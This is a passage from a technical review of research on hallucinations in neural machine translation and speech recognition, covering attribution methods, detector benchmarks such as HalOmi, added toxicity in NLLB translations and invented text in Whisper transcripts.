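Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, analysed the ordinary output of a Romanian-English model. They had no hallucination labels, so they treated 567 translations with human quality scores below 25 out of 100 as hallucinated and 3,134 with scores above 85 as correct. A sample of the low-scoring translations contained clear hallucinations, but this method also treats translations with other severe errors as hallucinated.

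One study scored each source word with integrated gradients, a method that adds up how strongly the prediction responds to a word as the input changes gradually from an empty sentence to the real one. It then calculated the entropy of the scores at each step of the translation. Entropy is low when a few source words account for most of the total and high when the scores are evenly spread. Entropy averaged 3.91 for the hallucinated translations and 3.51 for the correct ones, with standard deviations of about 0.5, so the two groups overlap considerably. Entropy also tends to rise with the number of words, and the study doesn't report matching the groups for sentence length.

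This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found that fewer source words made large contributions in hallucinations. But they averaged the contributions over the whole output before counting, while Tang and colleagues measured the spread one step at a time. In the invented four-word example, both findings hold at once:

| Measure | Correct translation | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at each step, in bits | 0.85 | 1.72 |
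| Source words averaging at least 20% | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Similarity of neighbouring steps | 0.12 | 1 |

The correct translation draws mainly on one source word at a time but eventually uses all of them. The two studies are therefore compatible, although neither shows that real hallucinations combine these features. High entropy is also consistent with the random-prefix results, but it isn't evidence of a low source contribution, since a large contribution can be widely spread too. Raunak and colleagues found, in contrast, that attention was less spread out for the memorised sentences that failed most easily, with an entropy of 1.85 against 2.70 for random ones. But their comparison used attention weights and concerned sentences prone to fail, not hallucinated translations themselves.

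Tang and colleagues also trained the model further with a penalty for high entropy. They translated its English output back into Romanian and compared the result with the source. On the worst group of sentences, this model scored 24.5 BLEU, while a model trained further without the penalty scored 10.7. On the sentences that had been correct from the start, the scores were 44.9 and 35.3. The penalty may therefore have improved translation in general, without acting on a cause specific to hallucination.

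### Why the results conflict

A forced prefix creates a conflict with the source that the model did not produce. If the source is about an election and the prefix is about football, the next word can't suit both. The training data contained no translations that switch to a different sentence midway, so continuing about football is a reasonable prediction, and the set-up almost guarantees a lower source share. By contrast, when a model hallucinates unaided, each word extends text that the model itself generated from the source. Voita and colleagues had already found that the source share was higher after the model's own prefixes than after human ones.

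Each pair in the study by Xu and colleagues compares a good translation of a clean sentence with a bad translation of a damaged one, so the extra 0.1 could come from the damage, if an odd word attracts more contribution whether or not the model hallucinates. Damaged sentences that the model still translated correctly would have been a useful control. The researchers also cut off outputs after 15 tokens, which leaves out the later part of longer translations, where the prefix normally gains influence.

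Their result still shows that detached output doesn't always come with a low source share, at least as relevance propagation measures it. It can't be used to estimate how common this is among natural hallucinations, which is why collections such as HalOmi, which *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes as naturally occurring, became important.

### What an induced failure can show

Inducing a failure gives good evidence about its cause, because if one added word is the only change to the input, that word triggered the failure. Tang and colleagues inserted an unknown-word marker into 200 sentences that their model had translated well. The translations suffered most when the marker came early. A common Romanian word in the same positions did much less damage, and the marker harmed an Estonian-English model's translations far less. The experiment therefore revealed a weakness with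 rare words in Tang and colleagues' particular model.

Induced failures are a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates in use. Guerreiro and colleagues repeated the three kinds of damage on translations from English into 31 languages. For languages with abundant training data, neither the three M2M models nor ChatGPT hallucinated at all. For languages with little data, the M2M models hallucinated in 0.08% to 0.30% of cases on average. Yet when the same models translated undamaged text between English and such languages, the average rates were 11% to 15%. The language pairs and the detectors differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but part of the gap arises because the test includes only sentences that the models translate well when undamaged. This excludes sentences on which they fail even without damage.

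Some artificial triggers resemble natural ones. In a manual analysis of translations by large language models, *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) links hallucinations to source text containing quotation marks, web addresses or words in capitals.

Writing the errors directly into the translations is riskier, because the editing can leave traces. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a detector on English translations of Sinhala sentences, having swapped names, altered numbers or made similar changes in the English. Its AUC fell from 0.970 to about chance when they removed the source, so the detector relied on the source. But a second version, trained without the source, reached 0.850 from clues in the English alone. They have not verified that the detector works on natural errors,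 and the thresholds they set on artificial data flagged too many real translations.

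## Detectors tested on translations labelled by professionals

Testing a detector on natural hallucinations requires a labelled collection of them, and such hallucinations are too rare to gather by reading translations at random. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, used existing detectors to find candidates and hired professional translators to label them. With this collection, researchers could also check whether translations that the source does not support have a low source contribution when nobody has tampered with the input.

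### The German-English collection

Guerreiro and colleagues trained an ordinary encoder-decoder model on two thirds of a set of 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs and used it to translate the rest. After they filtered out badly matched pairs, about 1.3 million translations remained. They scored these with ten detection methods. For each method, they generally took the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 chosen at random from roughly the worst 5,000. This gave them 3,415 different translations.

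The translators judged 2,048 of these correct, 1,073 wrong in some ordinary way and 294 hallucinated. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) reused the collection in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, but reported 323 hallucinations and 1,044 other errors from a pool of 1.8 million. Both sets of figures add up to 1,367 bad translations, so the papers seem to class 29 of them differently. The larger pool may be the number before filtering.

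The 294 hallucinations fall into three categories. In 118 fully detached cases, the translation was fluent but unrelated to the source. For a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and breathing deeply, the model wrote "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Another 90 were strongly detached but kept some connection to the source. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. The remaining 86 were oscillatory, with senseless repetition, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." Omissions and mistranslated names counted as ordinary errors rather than hallucinations.

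Two professional translators labelled the same 400 translations. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.89 for fully detached translations and 0.86 for oscillatory ones, but only 0.45 for strongly detached ones. Results for strongly detached hallucinations therefore depend on a category that the professionals applied inconsistently.

The translators compared each translation with its source, so their labels record whether the source supports the translation. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model was detached from the source while it was writing.

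The fully detached translations in the collection included only 44 different sentences, so the model gave some of the same sentences for unrelated sources. Only four of the 44 were exact copies of English sentences in the training data, but the sentences contained long stretches of text that occur there often. This suggests that the model was defaulting to phrases common in its training data, although it doesn't show which documents they came from.

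### Confidence beats the purpose-built detectors

One of the ten methods was sequence log-probability, which measures how confident the model was in its own translation. For a translation of L words, it is

(1/L) × Σ log p(word k | source, earlier words),

where the sum runs over all the words. If the model gave every word a probability of 0.9, the score is −0.11. If it gave every word a probability of 0.3, the score is −1.20. The score costs almost nothing, since the model computes these probabilities anyway.

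Guerreiro and colleagues found that log-probability caught more hallucinations than any of the methods designed to detect them. It did about as well as COMET, a quality metric that needs a human translation to compare the output with.

Many of the purpose-built methods did badly. One of the worst was a detector trained on artificially altered translations, because most of the translations it flagged were correct. Nearly all the translations with unusually high attention to the end marker of the source were also correct, although researchers had taken this pattern as a sign of hallucination. A rule for detecting repeated phrases raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory cases. COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no human translation, missed almost all the fully detached cases. It was good at recognising poor translations but not at ranking the worst of them. An overlap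 threshold of 1%, similar to those used to define hallucinations in experiments that induce them, flagged only two of the 1.3 million translations.

These comparisons leave out any hallucination that none of the ten methods ranked among the worst, because the translators never saw it. "90% recall" on this collection therefore means 90% of the hallucinations that at least one method had ranked among the worst.

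Log-probability is also a weak indicator of where a word came from. A model can give a word low probability because the source is odd, because several translations are equally good or because the sentence is very short. It can also give high probability to a stock phrase that the source does not support.

Guerreiro and colleagues learned more about the causes by retranslating the same sentences with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Hallucinations changed more than other translations. For each of 200 translations flagged by log-probability, they generated ten alternatives this way and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell to about a third. In most cases, the model was able to translate the sentence but had gone wrong on the first attempt. Fully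 detached translations were the hardest to repair, which fits the idea that they come from phrases the model learned too well.

### Source contribution on natural hallucinations

Dale and colleagues then tested the source contribution. They used ALTI+, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers, to compute it for every word of a translation, and took the average as the score. They compared this score with log-probability and with several models other than the one that produced the translation.

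The table gives the AUC and the precision at 90% recall. This precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

| Detector | All: AUC | All: precision | Fully detached: AUC | Fully detached: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
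| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |

Source contribution was more than twice as precise as log-probability at detecting fully detached translations, but barely more precise at detecting hallucinations in general. Its 12.5% precision on hallucinations in general is poor, since flagging every translation in the collection would have given about 9.5%. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, someone using source contribution would have to read about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, compared with about 1,100 using LaBSE.

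Dale and colleagues suggest that the averaging is responsible. Suppose, for illustration, that words normally have a source share of 0.6, and that in a 20-word translation the model invents five words with a share of 0.2. The average is still 0.5, so the translation is easy to mistake for an ordinary one. If the model invents all 20 words, the average is 0.2. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, report results by category that fit this explanation. Source contribution had an AUC of 0.982 for fully detached translations, 0.738 for strongly detached ones and 0.714 for oscillatory ones. Averaging is probably not the whole reason for the oscillatory figure, because a model that repeats itself may keep drawing on the same few source words.

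The small difference between log-probability and source contribution for all hallucinations is also hard to interpret because the collection was selected partly by log-probability but not by source contribution. The collection therefore contains many correct translations that log-probability wrongly ranked as suspicious, which lowers log-probability's score, but also many hallucinations that it rightly ranked as suspicious, which raises the score. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

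The result for fully detached translations is more informative, because it bears on the disagreement among the experiments with induced hallucinations. Forced prefixes lowered the source contribution, while Xu and colleagues found it slightly higher when they damaged the source. The translations here involved neither intervention, and their source contribution was low. This is good evidence that translations fully detached from the source in meaning also tend to have a low source contribution, at least in this German-English model and as measured by ALTI+. However, the evidence is narrower than the AUC of 0.987 suggests. The 118 cases contain only 44 different sentences, so the score partly reflects how the model behaves when it produces a few phrases it often repeats.

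### Comparing meanings without looking inside

LaBSE did best overall without any access to the translation model. It turns a sentence in any language it supports into a vector, and the angle between the vectors of a source and its translation measures how similar they are. Its developers trained it to pick out the true translation of a sentence from a set of alternatives, which is close to the task of spotting a detached translation. LASER compares vectors in the same way, but it was trained with a different objective and did no better than log-probability.

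The XNLI detector uses a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Dale and colleagues multiplied the probability that the translation follows from the source by the probability that the source follows from the translation. This penalises omissions as well as additions, so the detector also flagged many translations that had only left something out.

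These outside models measure whether the source supports the translation. They can detect unsupported content, but they give the same score whether the translation model ignored the source or misread it. Source contribution can't reveal a misreading. Because the definitions don't imply that the two kinds of detector will agree, their close agreement on fully detached translations is a finding about these hallucinations.

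COMET-QE seems to have done poorly because its training data contained few very bad translations. In their study of optimal transport, Guerreiro and colleagues tested a later version, CometKiwi, whose training data included many hallucinations. Its AUC on the collection was 0.870, compared with 0.702 for COMET-QE.

### Looking for abnormal attention

Optimal transport measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Guerreiro and colleagues applied it to attention weights. For each translation, they averaged the last decoder layer's cross-attention weights over all the output words, which gives one weight per source word, and these weights sum to one. They reasoned that this distribution should look abnormal if the model is ignoring its source.

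They measured abnormality in two ways and combined the results. The simpler measure is the distance between the distribution and an even one. If four source words receive 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 0.45, because that much of the total would have to move to give each word 0.25. The other measure compares the distribution with those of up to 1,000 good translations of similar length and averages the four smallest distances, so a translation gets a low score if its distribution is similar to those of just a few good ones.

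On the German-English collection, the combined detector reached an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.834 for log-probability. Most of the gain came from oscillatory translations, for which the AUC rose from 0.711 to 0.857. Guerreiro and colleagues saw similar trends for Romanian-English and Nepali-English, where they had to infer hallucinations from human quality scores. When researchers applied the detector to another model, it no longer looked like an improvement.

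### Eighteen translation directions

*HalOmi* covers 18 translation directions instead of one. Dale and colleagues used the smallest version of NLLB-200, a multilingual model from Meta, to translate between English and five languages with plentiful training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three with little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). They also used it to translate between Spanish and Yoruba, although it was not trained on translations between these two languages. The texts came from a standard translation benchmark and, for some directions, from comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, which are noisier.

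The researchers chose some translations at random, some with a bias towards suspicious ones, and some because they had the worst detector scores. One professional translator labelled each set and another reviewed the labels. A translation counted as a full hallucination if at most two of its words had a basis in the source, and as a partial one if at least three words had no basis there. Translations with only one or two invented words formed the mildest class. After cleaning, each language direction had between 144 and 197 translations.

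Since there were several degrees of severity, Dale and colleagues extended the AUC to mean the share of pairs with different labels that a detector puts in the right order. They show many of their results as charts. Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024), in *OTTAWA*, list them as numbers and add a detector of their own. These are the averages for detecting hallucinations in whole sentences:

| Detector | Plentiful data | Little data | Spanish and Yoruba |
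|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Source contribution | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Abnormal attention | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| LaBSE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| OTTAWA | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Log-probability was the most consistent of the detectors that use only the translation model. It averaged 0.79 over all 18 directions, against 0.74 for source contribution. Its lowest score in any direction was 0.59, while source contribution fell to 0.36 for English into Russian, which is worse than guessing. Source contribution did better for English into German, scoring 0.97 against 0.85 for log-probability. These swings may be partly noise, because in some directions as few as 3% of the translations, or about five sentences, contained hallucinations, and one or two of them could change the score considerably.

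The attention-based detector fell to near chance. Dale and colleagues checked that they had built it correctly by running it on the German-English collection, where their scores were within about two points of the original ones. A more likely explanation is the way NLLB distributes its attention. Most of its attention heads put about 75% of their weight on the end marker, a pattern that also made attention weights misleading in the model Ferrando and colleagues studied. But removing the marker from the calculation hardly helped, and no version of the detector averaged more than 0.55. The detector did somewhat better at finding omissions, where the original version averaged 0.71.

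The outside models did worse on languages with little training data. LaBSE dropped from 0.89 to 0.66, and XNLI fell close to chance. These models were themselves trained on little text in such languages, so they can't determine whether a Kashmiri sentence means the same as an English one. BLASER 2.0-QE was the exception. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers tuned it on 123,400 human-rated translations from 24 systems, covering 62 language pairs. It therefore depends on human-rated translations, the kind of data that is scarcest for these languages.

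OTTAWA uses LaBSE vectors to match each word of the translation to words in the source. It includes an artificial empty word, so it can match a translated word there when no source word fits well, instead of forcing a poor match. This matters for hallucinations because ordinary alignment tools assume that most words have a counterpart. OTTAWA averaged 0.79 over the 18 directions, compared with 0.72 for standard optimal transport using the same vectors, but it inherits LaBSE's weakness in languages with little data.

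### Scores for single words

HalOmi also marks which words the model invented, so researchers can test detectors on words instead of sentences. This removes the averaging that seemed to lower the scores of source contribution. On individual words, source contribution had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for both log-probability and OTTAWA.

Dale and colleagues noticed a weakness in log-probability, which tends to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, where the model still has many ways to continue. Source contribution tends to flag the endings of words, which the model can often complete from the prefix alone. A simple classifier that combined such measures did noticeably better than either one, as one might expect if they make different mistakes.

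Dale and colleagues also tried a contrastive version of log-probability, which compares the model's prediction with and without the source:

log p(word | source, earlier words) − log p(word | empty source, earlier words)

A positive value means that the source made the word more probable, and a value near zero means that it made little difference. The following probabilities are invented:

| Word | With source | Without source | Log-probability | Contrastive |
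|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat", a correct translation | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.51 | 3.40 |
| "of", in "because of" | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| "friendly", in a stock phrase | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.00 |

Ordinary log-probability makes "cat" look like the most doubtful of the three words. The contrastive version shows that "cat" depends on the source and "friendly" does not. But it also gives the correct word "of" a value near zero, because the preceding word makes "of" predictable.

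For languages with plentiful data, the contrastive version was better at detecting invented words. It also measures dependence more closely than a decomposition does, although it misses indirect dependence through the prefix. It requires a second run of the model with an empty source, an unusual input that may produce unusual predictions.

### Natural and artificial errors compared

The same annotators' guidelines can apply to artificial errors, so HalOmi allowed a direct test of whether artificial errors are a good substitute for natural ones. Dale and colleagues multiplied the output of every cross-attention layer in NLLB by 0.3, which weakens the signal from the source, and had the resulting translations labelled in the same way.

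| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Artificial hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Source contribution | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Abnormal attention | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Log-probability did better than source contribution on natural errors but worse on artificial ones. This reversal remained when the researchers selected equal numbers of each type of error from each translation direction and kind of text. In that selection, log-probability scored 0.81 on natural errors and 0.76 on artificial ones, while source contribution scored 0.77 and 0.83. A different mix of errors therefore doesn't explain the reversal.

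The reversal is easy to understand because weakening cross-attention reduces the source contribution almost by definition, which gives a detector that measures it an unfair advantage. Forced prefixes give that detector a similar advantage.

### How many flags would be right

Labelled collections contain far more hallucinations than ordinary output does, which makes detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. The share of flags that are right is

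(recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the base rate is the share of outputs that are hallucinations, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other outputs that the detector flags.

If one output in 10,000 is a hallucination, a million outputs contain 100 hallucinations. A detector that catches 90% of hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 9,999 of the other 999,900 outputs. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

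The assumed base rate is realistic for a model with plentiful training data. Guerreiro and colleagues found 294 hallucinations among about 1.3 million translations, or just over two in 10,000. This is a minimum because translators read only the suspicious translations.

The false-alarm rate may be above 1%. In the optimal-transport study, Guerreiro and colleagues report false-alarm rates at 90% recall of 59% for log-probability and 27% for LaBSE, counting hallucinations of every type. For fully detached translations, the rates were 4.6% for log-probability, 2.2% for source contribution and 0.5% for LaBSE. All of these rates should be lower on ordinary output, since the correct translations in the collection were included because some method had flagged them as suspicious. But the collection contains no random sample from which to estimate how much lower.

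The same hypothetical detector's flags would be right much more often where hallucinations are common. If one output in ten is a hallucination, roughly the rate in the worst-served languages that M2M translates, 91% of the flags would be right. However, real detectors are weaker in these languages.

How much false alarms matter also depends on what happens after a translation is flagged. 10,000 false alarms for 90 hallucinations is far too many if a person has to read every flagged translation, but most of them do little harm if the software just translates the sentence again. Guerreiro and colleagues found that almost all the correct translations in their repair experiment stayed correct. Dale and colleagues repeated the experiment on 200 sentences, and the model had originally hallucinated on 55% of them. Using LaBSE to choose the best of several new translations reduced this to 16%, and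 using COMET-QE reduced it to 22%. Source contribution reduced hallucinations about as much as COMET-QE did, without needing an outside model.

### How far detectors agree in 2026

Several detectors would help more if they agreed on which translations were bad. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke had eight systems translate the same 1,485 Sinhala sentences into English and recorded which of three warning signals each translation set off. Their own detector, trained on artificial errors, gave a warning if it flagged at least one word. The log-probability signal marked the 30% of each system's translations in which that system was least confident. LaBSE marked a translation if its similarity to the source was below 0.80.

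The systems with the fewest and the most warnings from the trained detector were a small NLLB model and OPUS-MT, an open translation model.

| Translations flagged by | NLLB, 600 million parameters | OPUS-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 51 | 433 |
| Trained detector and log-probability | 28 | 237 |
| Trained detector and LaBSE | 7 | 233 |
| All three | 6 | 134 |

Log-probability flags 30% of all translations, so by chance alone it would have flagged about 15 of the NLLB translations and 130 of the OPUS-MT translations that the trained detector flagged. The actual overlap was nearly twice that for both models, so the two signals share some information. But LaBSE did not flag 44 of the 51 NLLB translations that the trained detector flagged.

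The rank correlation between log-probability and the share of words that the trained detector flagged was also weakest for the NLLB models (−0.10 and −0.13), which produced the fewest warnings. It was strongest for a version of mT5 adapted to Sinhala (−0.44). The correlations are negative because lower confidence goes with more flagged words.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke suggest that strong systems are often confident in the errors they still make. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if most of the remaining flags were false alarms. Their detector was trained on labels that mark some harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", as hallucinations, and no translator has checked its flags on the eight systems. For 22 of the NLLB translations, only the trained detector raised a flag. These could be fluent hallucinations that the other two signals missed, or good translations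 in slightly different words.

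## Harmful words absent from the input in translation and speech recognition

Most of the invented text in the labelled translation collections is wrong but would do little other damage. Researchers have also studied additions that are harmful in themselves. Translation models sometimes insert insults and obscenities that the original lacks, and Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke, some of them violent. These studies cover far more output than the labelled collections do.

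### Offensive words in translation

*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "added toxicity" for offensive language that appears in a translation but not in its source. The researchers used a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences come from HolisticBias, a dataset made by filling templates with nouns and nearly 600 descriptions of people, as in "I am a disabled parent." The researchers counted a translation as toxic if it contained at least one entry from a list of offensive words in its language. The English list flagged none of the original sentences, so any toxicity found in a translation was added.

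By this measure, between 0% and 5% of translations were toxic, depending on the language. The researchers excluded languages above 5% because they judged the word lists faulty, so the upper limit is partly their choice. The average rate was 0.36%, and all but 13 languages were below 1%. Some of the remaining lists were unreliable too. Native speakers confirmed all 1,827 flagged translations in Spanish and all but one of the 898 in French, but they rejected 59% of the 49 in Simplified Chinese and 36% of the 1,192 in Western Persian.

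The rates also depend heavily on the test sentences. On a standard benchmark of more formal text, the same check in eight translation directions confirmed only five toxic translations. HolisticBias contains many words that are hard to translate, and the highest rate, 3.0%, was for nonsense words such as "blicket" and "coodle". The large model was especially likely to produce insults for "doff", another word in that group, but a smaller model was not. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that the large model may have associated it with "dof", South African slang for "stupid". If so, a word in the source triggered an insult that came from the model's stored knowledge.

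Costa-jussà and colleagues describe two ways toxicity can arise. A toxic word is hallucinated if nothing in the source corresponds to it. The model translated "I love being chubby" into French as "J'adore être une grosse chatte". "Grosse" translates "chubby", but the source has no counterpart for "chatte", which means a female cat and is also a vulgar word for genitals. A toxic word is mistranslated if it replaces a harmless source word. In "Hi! I'm a gangly child", the model translated "gangly" into Catalan as "malparit", which means "bastard". A few cases fall between a mistranslation and a correct translation. For "queer", the model sometimes produced a Spanish slur with a related meaning but a very different level of offence.

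### The source share of a toxic word

A hallucinated word can be expected to depend little on the source, while a mistranslated word might depend on it about as much as a correct one. Costa-jussà and colleagues used ALTI+ to measure the source's contribution to each word and found a mean of 37.5% for toxic words and 39.0% for all words. Among words that ALTI+ matched to a description such as "gangly", the difference was even smaller, with means of 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for the others.

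The researchers called a source contribution high if it was above 40%. Among the words matched to a description, 45.6% of the toxic ones and 54.8% of the others had a high source contribution. They took this as a sign that mistranslation caused much of the toxicity and that the rest might be linked to hallucination.

The 40% threshold can't separate hallucinated toxic words from mistranslated ones, because 45.2% of the non-toxic words also fell below it, and a model can't be hallucinating almost half of its ordinary words. The researchers had also picked 40% because toxicity was particularly common in that region of the same data. ALTI+ matches each output word to whichever source word contributed most, so even a word that translates nothing gets a match. The annotators judged only whether words were toxic, so there were no human labels of hallucinations and mistranslations to test the threshold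 against directly.

The researchers then combined source contribution with a measure of instability. They kept the description and template fixed, varied the noun across 30 options, and recorded which word the model used for the description each time. If pₖ is the share of those translations that use word k, the Gini impurity is

1 − Σ pₖ².

The impurity is 0 if the model always uses the same word and about 0.97 if it uses 30 different ones. The flagging rule required a source contribution below 40% and an impurity above 0.9, which the model can reach only by using at least 11 different words.

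This rule flagged 11.0% of all translations and caught 22.3% of the toxic ones. Only 0.60% of the flagged translations were toxic, compared with 0.30% of all translations, so more than 99% of the flags were false alarms. The rule performed almost identically on 20 languages that the researchers had set aside. They present it as a way to explain toxicity and say that it is not a detection method.

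They also report that source contribution differed significantly between toxic and non-toxic translations in 84% of the languages that had any toxicity. This doesn't show that source contribution can reliably detect toxicity, because with enough data even a tiny difference can be significant, and a detector needs the two groups to overlap very little.

Suppose 1,700 toxic words in one language have an average source contribution of 40.1%, a far larger number of other words average 40.7%, and both groups have a standard deviation of 8 points. (The standard deviation is invented, but 1,700 is about 0.36% of the sentences.) The toxic words' average then has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the 0.6-point difference is about three standard errors and statistically significant. Yet using source contribution to tell toxic words from other words would give an AUC of only 0.52, barely better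 than guessing.

The 84% figure also overstates the evidence in other ways. It comes from a test that counts a difference in either direction. When Costa-jussà and colleagues tested only whether toxic words were more likely to fall below 40%, the result was significant in 59% of the languages. Both tests treat the sentences as independent, although the word "queer" alone produced 374 of the toxic translations into Kinyarwanda.

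### Changing the search or the training data

Intervening in the model can provide better evidence about causes than comparing averages. In *ReSeTOX*, García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023) tried to remove toxicity during translation. A classifier checks the partial translation at each step. If it finds toxicity, the software makes toxic words less probable by adjusting the vectors that the decoder's self-attention uses, with a penalty for departing from the original predictions. It then repeats the step and ranks the candidate translations again.

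The method reduced toxic translations by an average of 57% across 164 languages. In most languages, the same word lists guided the corrections and measured their success. However, three Spanish speakers who compared 200 translations also judged the corrected versions less toxic and more accurate. The corrections didn't always restore the meaning. In the French translation of "a stinky guy", the method replaced a swear word with the right adjective, but in the Catalan translation of "a shaggy veteran", it removed an obscenity without adding a word for "shaggy".

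ReSeTOX tended to work better in languages where source contribution was low. The correlation between a language's average source contribution and its reduction in toxicity was −0.39 for languages with little training data and −0.07 for those with plenty. García Gilabert and colleagues conclude that the method is better at fixing hallucinated toxicity than mistranslated toxicity. This is plausible, because a model that has learned the wrong translation of a word may have no better candidate to switch to. But the correlation compares languages rather than words, and even −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation.

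Retraining gave clearer results. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained small models to translate from English into eight languages, with and without the sentence pairs in which one side contained more toxic words than the other. Removing those pairs reduced the number of toxic translations from 2,320 to 247 in Spanish and from 3,697 to 70 in Kinyarwanda, with almost no change in translation quality. The counts are noisy, since a milder filter raised the number in Basque from 1,167 to 1,373, but chance is unlikely to explain reductions this large. The results suggest that the models learned much of their toxicity from the mismatched pairs. The experiment tested whether a whole class of training examples was the source of the toxicity, and it did so without measuring source contribution.

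### Invented sentences in transcripts

Whisper has the same encoder-decoder design as many translation models, but its input is audio instead of a source sentence. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle and Microsoft offered Whisper on their cloud platforms and that people had downloaded one version more than 4.2 million times in a month.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran each recording twice, in April and May 2023, and looked for transcripts that differed from each other and were longer than what the person had said. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash. Such differences between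 runs made invented text easier to find.

After a manual check, the researchers found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. It appeared in 312 of about 26,000 transcripts, or 1.2%, when each run is counted separately. These figures are minimums, because the method misses any invention that was the same in both runs.

The researchers classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful, which is about one in 220 of all transcripts:

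- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. A speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people".
- 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions.
- 8% imitated an authority such as a broadcaster or a website. This category is broad enough to include "Thank you for watching!" after a sentence about Cinderella.

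Invented text appeared in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the other speakers. Speakers with aphasia also paused for longer, with no voice in an average of 41% of their recording time, compared with 15% for the others. In a regression, a larger share of non-vocal time and a larger number of spoken words each predicted invented text. The link with pauses is consistent with the decoder continuing to produce text when it has little speech to work from, but the evidence comes from observing existing recordings, so pauses may not be the cause.

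When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12. Some decline was to be expected, since they had selected recordings on which it had failed at least once. But it had failed in 83% of the earlier runs on those recordings, so most of the improvement was probably real. The researchers attribute the improvement to an update to Whisper in late November.

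They also ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison put Whisper at a disadvantage, because it used only recordings on which Whisper had failed and could not reveal any on which only a competitor fails. More recent recognisers do have the problem, at least on noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that all six recognisers it tested performed worse for speakers with aphasia, although that result concerns overall performance, not invented text specifically.

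### Audio that contains no speech

Koenecke and colleagues needed human transcripts to tell which words the model had invented. When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so the model must have added every word in its output, and no human labeling is needed.

The words can still depend on the audio even when it contains no words to transcribe. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives examples in which Whisper transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn as "the train is coming up".

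Stock phrases are more common than harmful words. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings of noises, natural sounds and silence. It wrote text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 25% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Outputs that occurred more than once made up 67% of the total. Some were subtitle credits, and at least one was an obscene threat.

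Barański and colleagues attribute the stock phrases to training on video transcripts. The phrases' content makes this convincing, although the team did not trace any phrase to a particular training file. The choice of phrase often had little to do with the sound. When the team cut or extended 200 recordings to a new length, at most 31% of the invented texts matched the text from the original recording. Length also affected how often Whisper wrote anything. It produced text for 12% of recordings at 10 seconds and 62% at 30 seconds.

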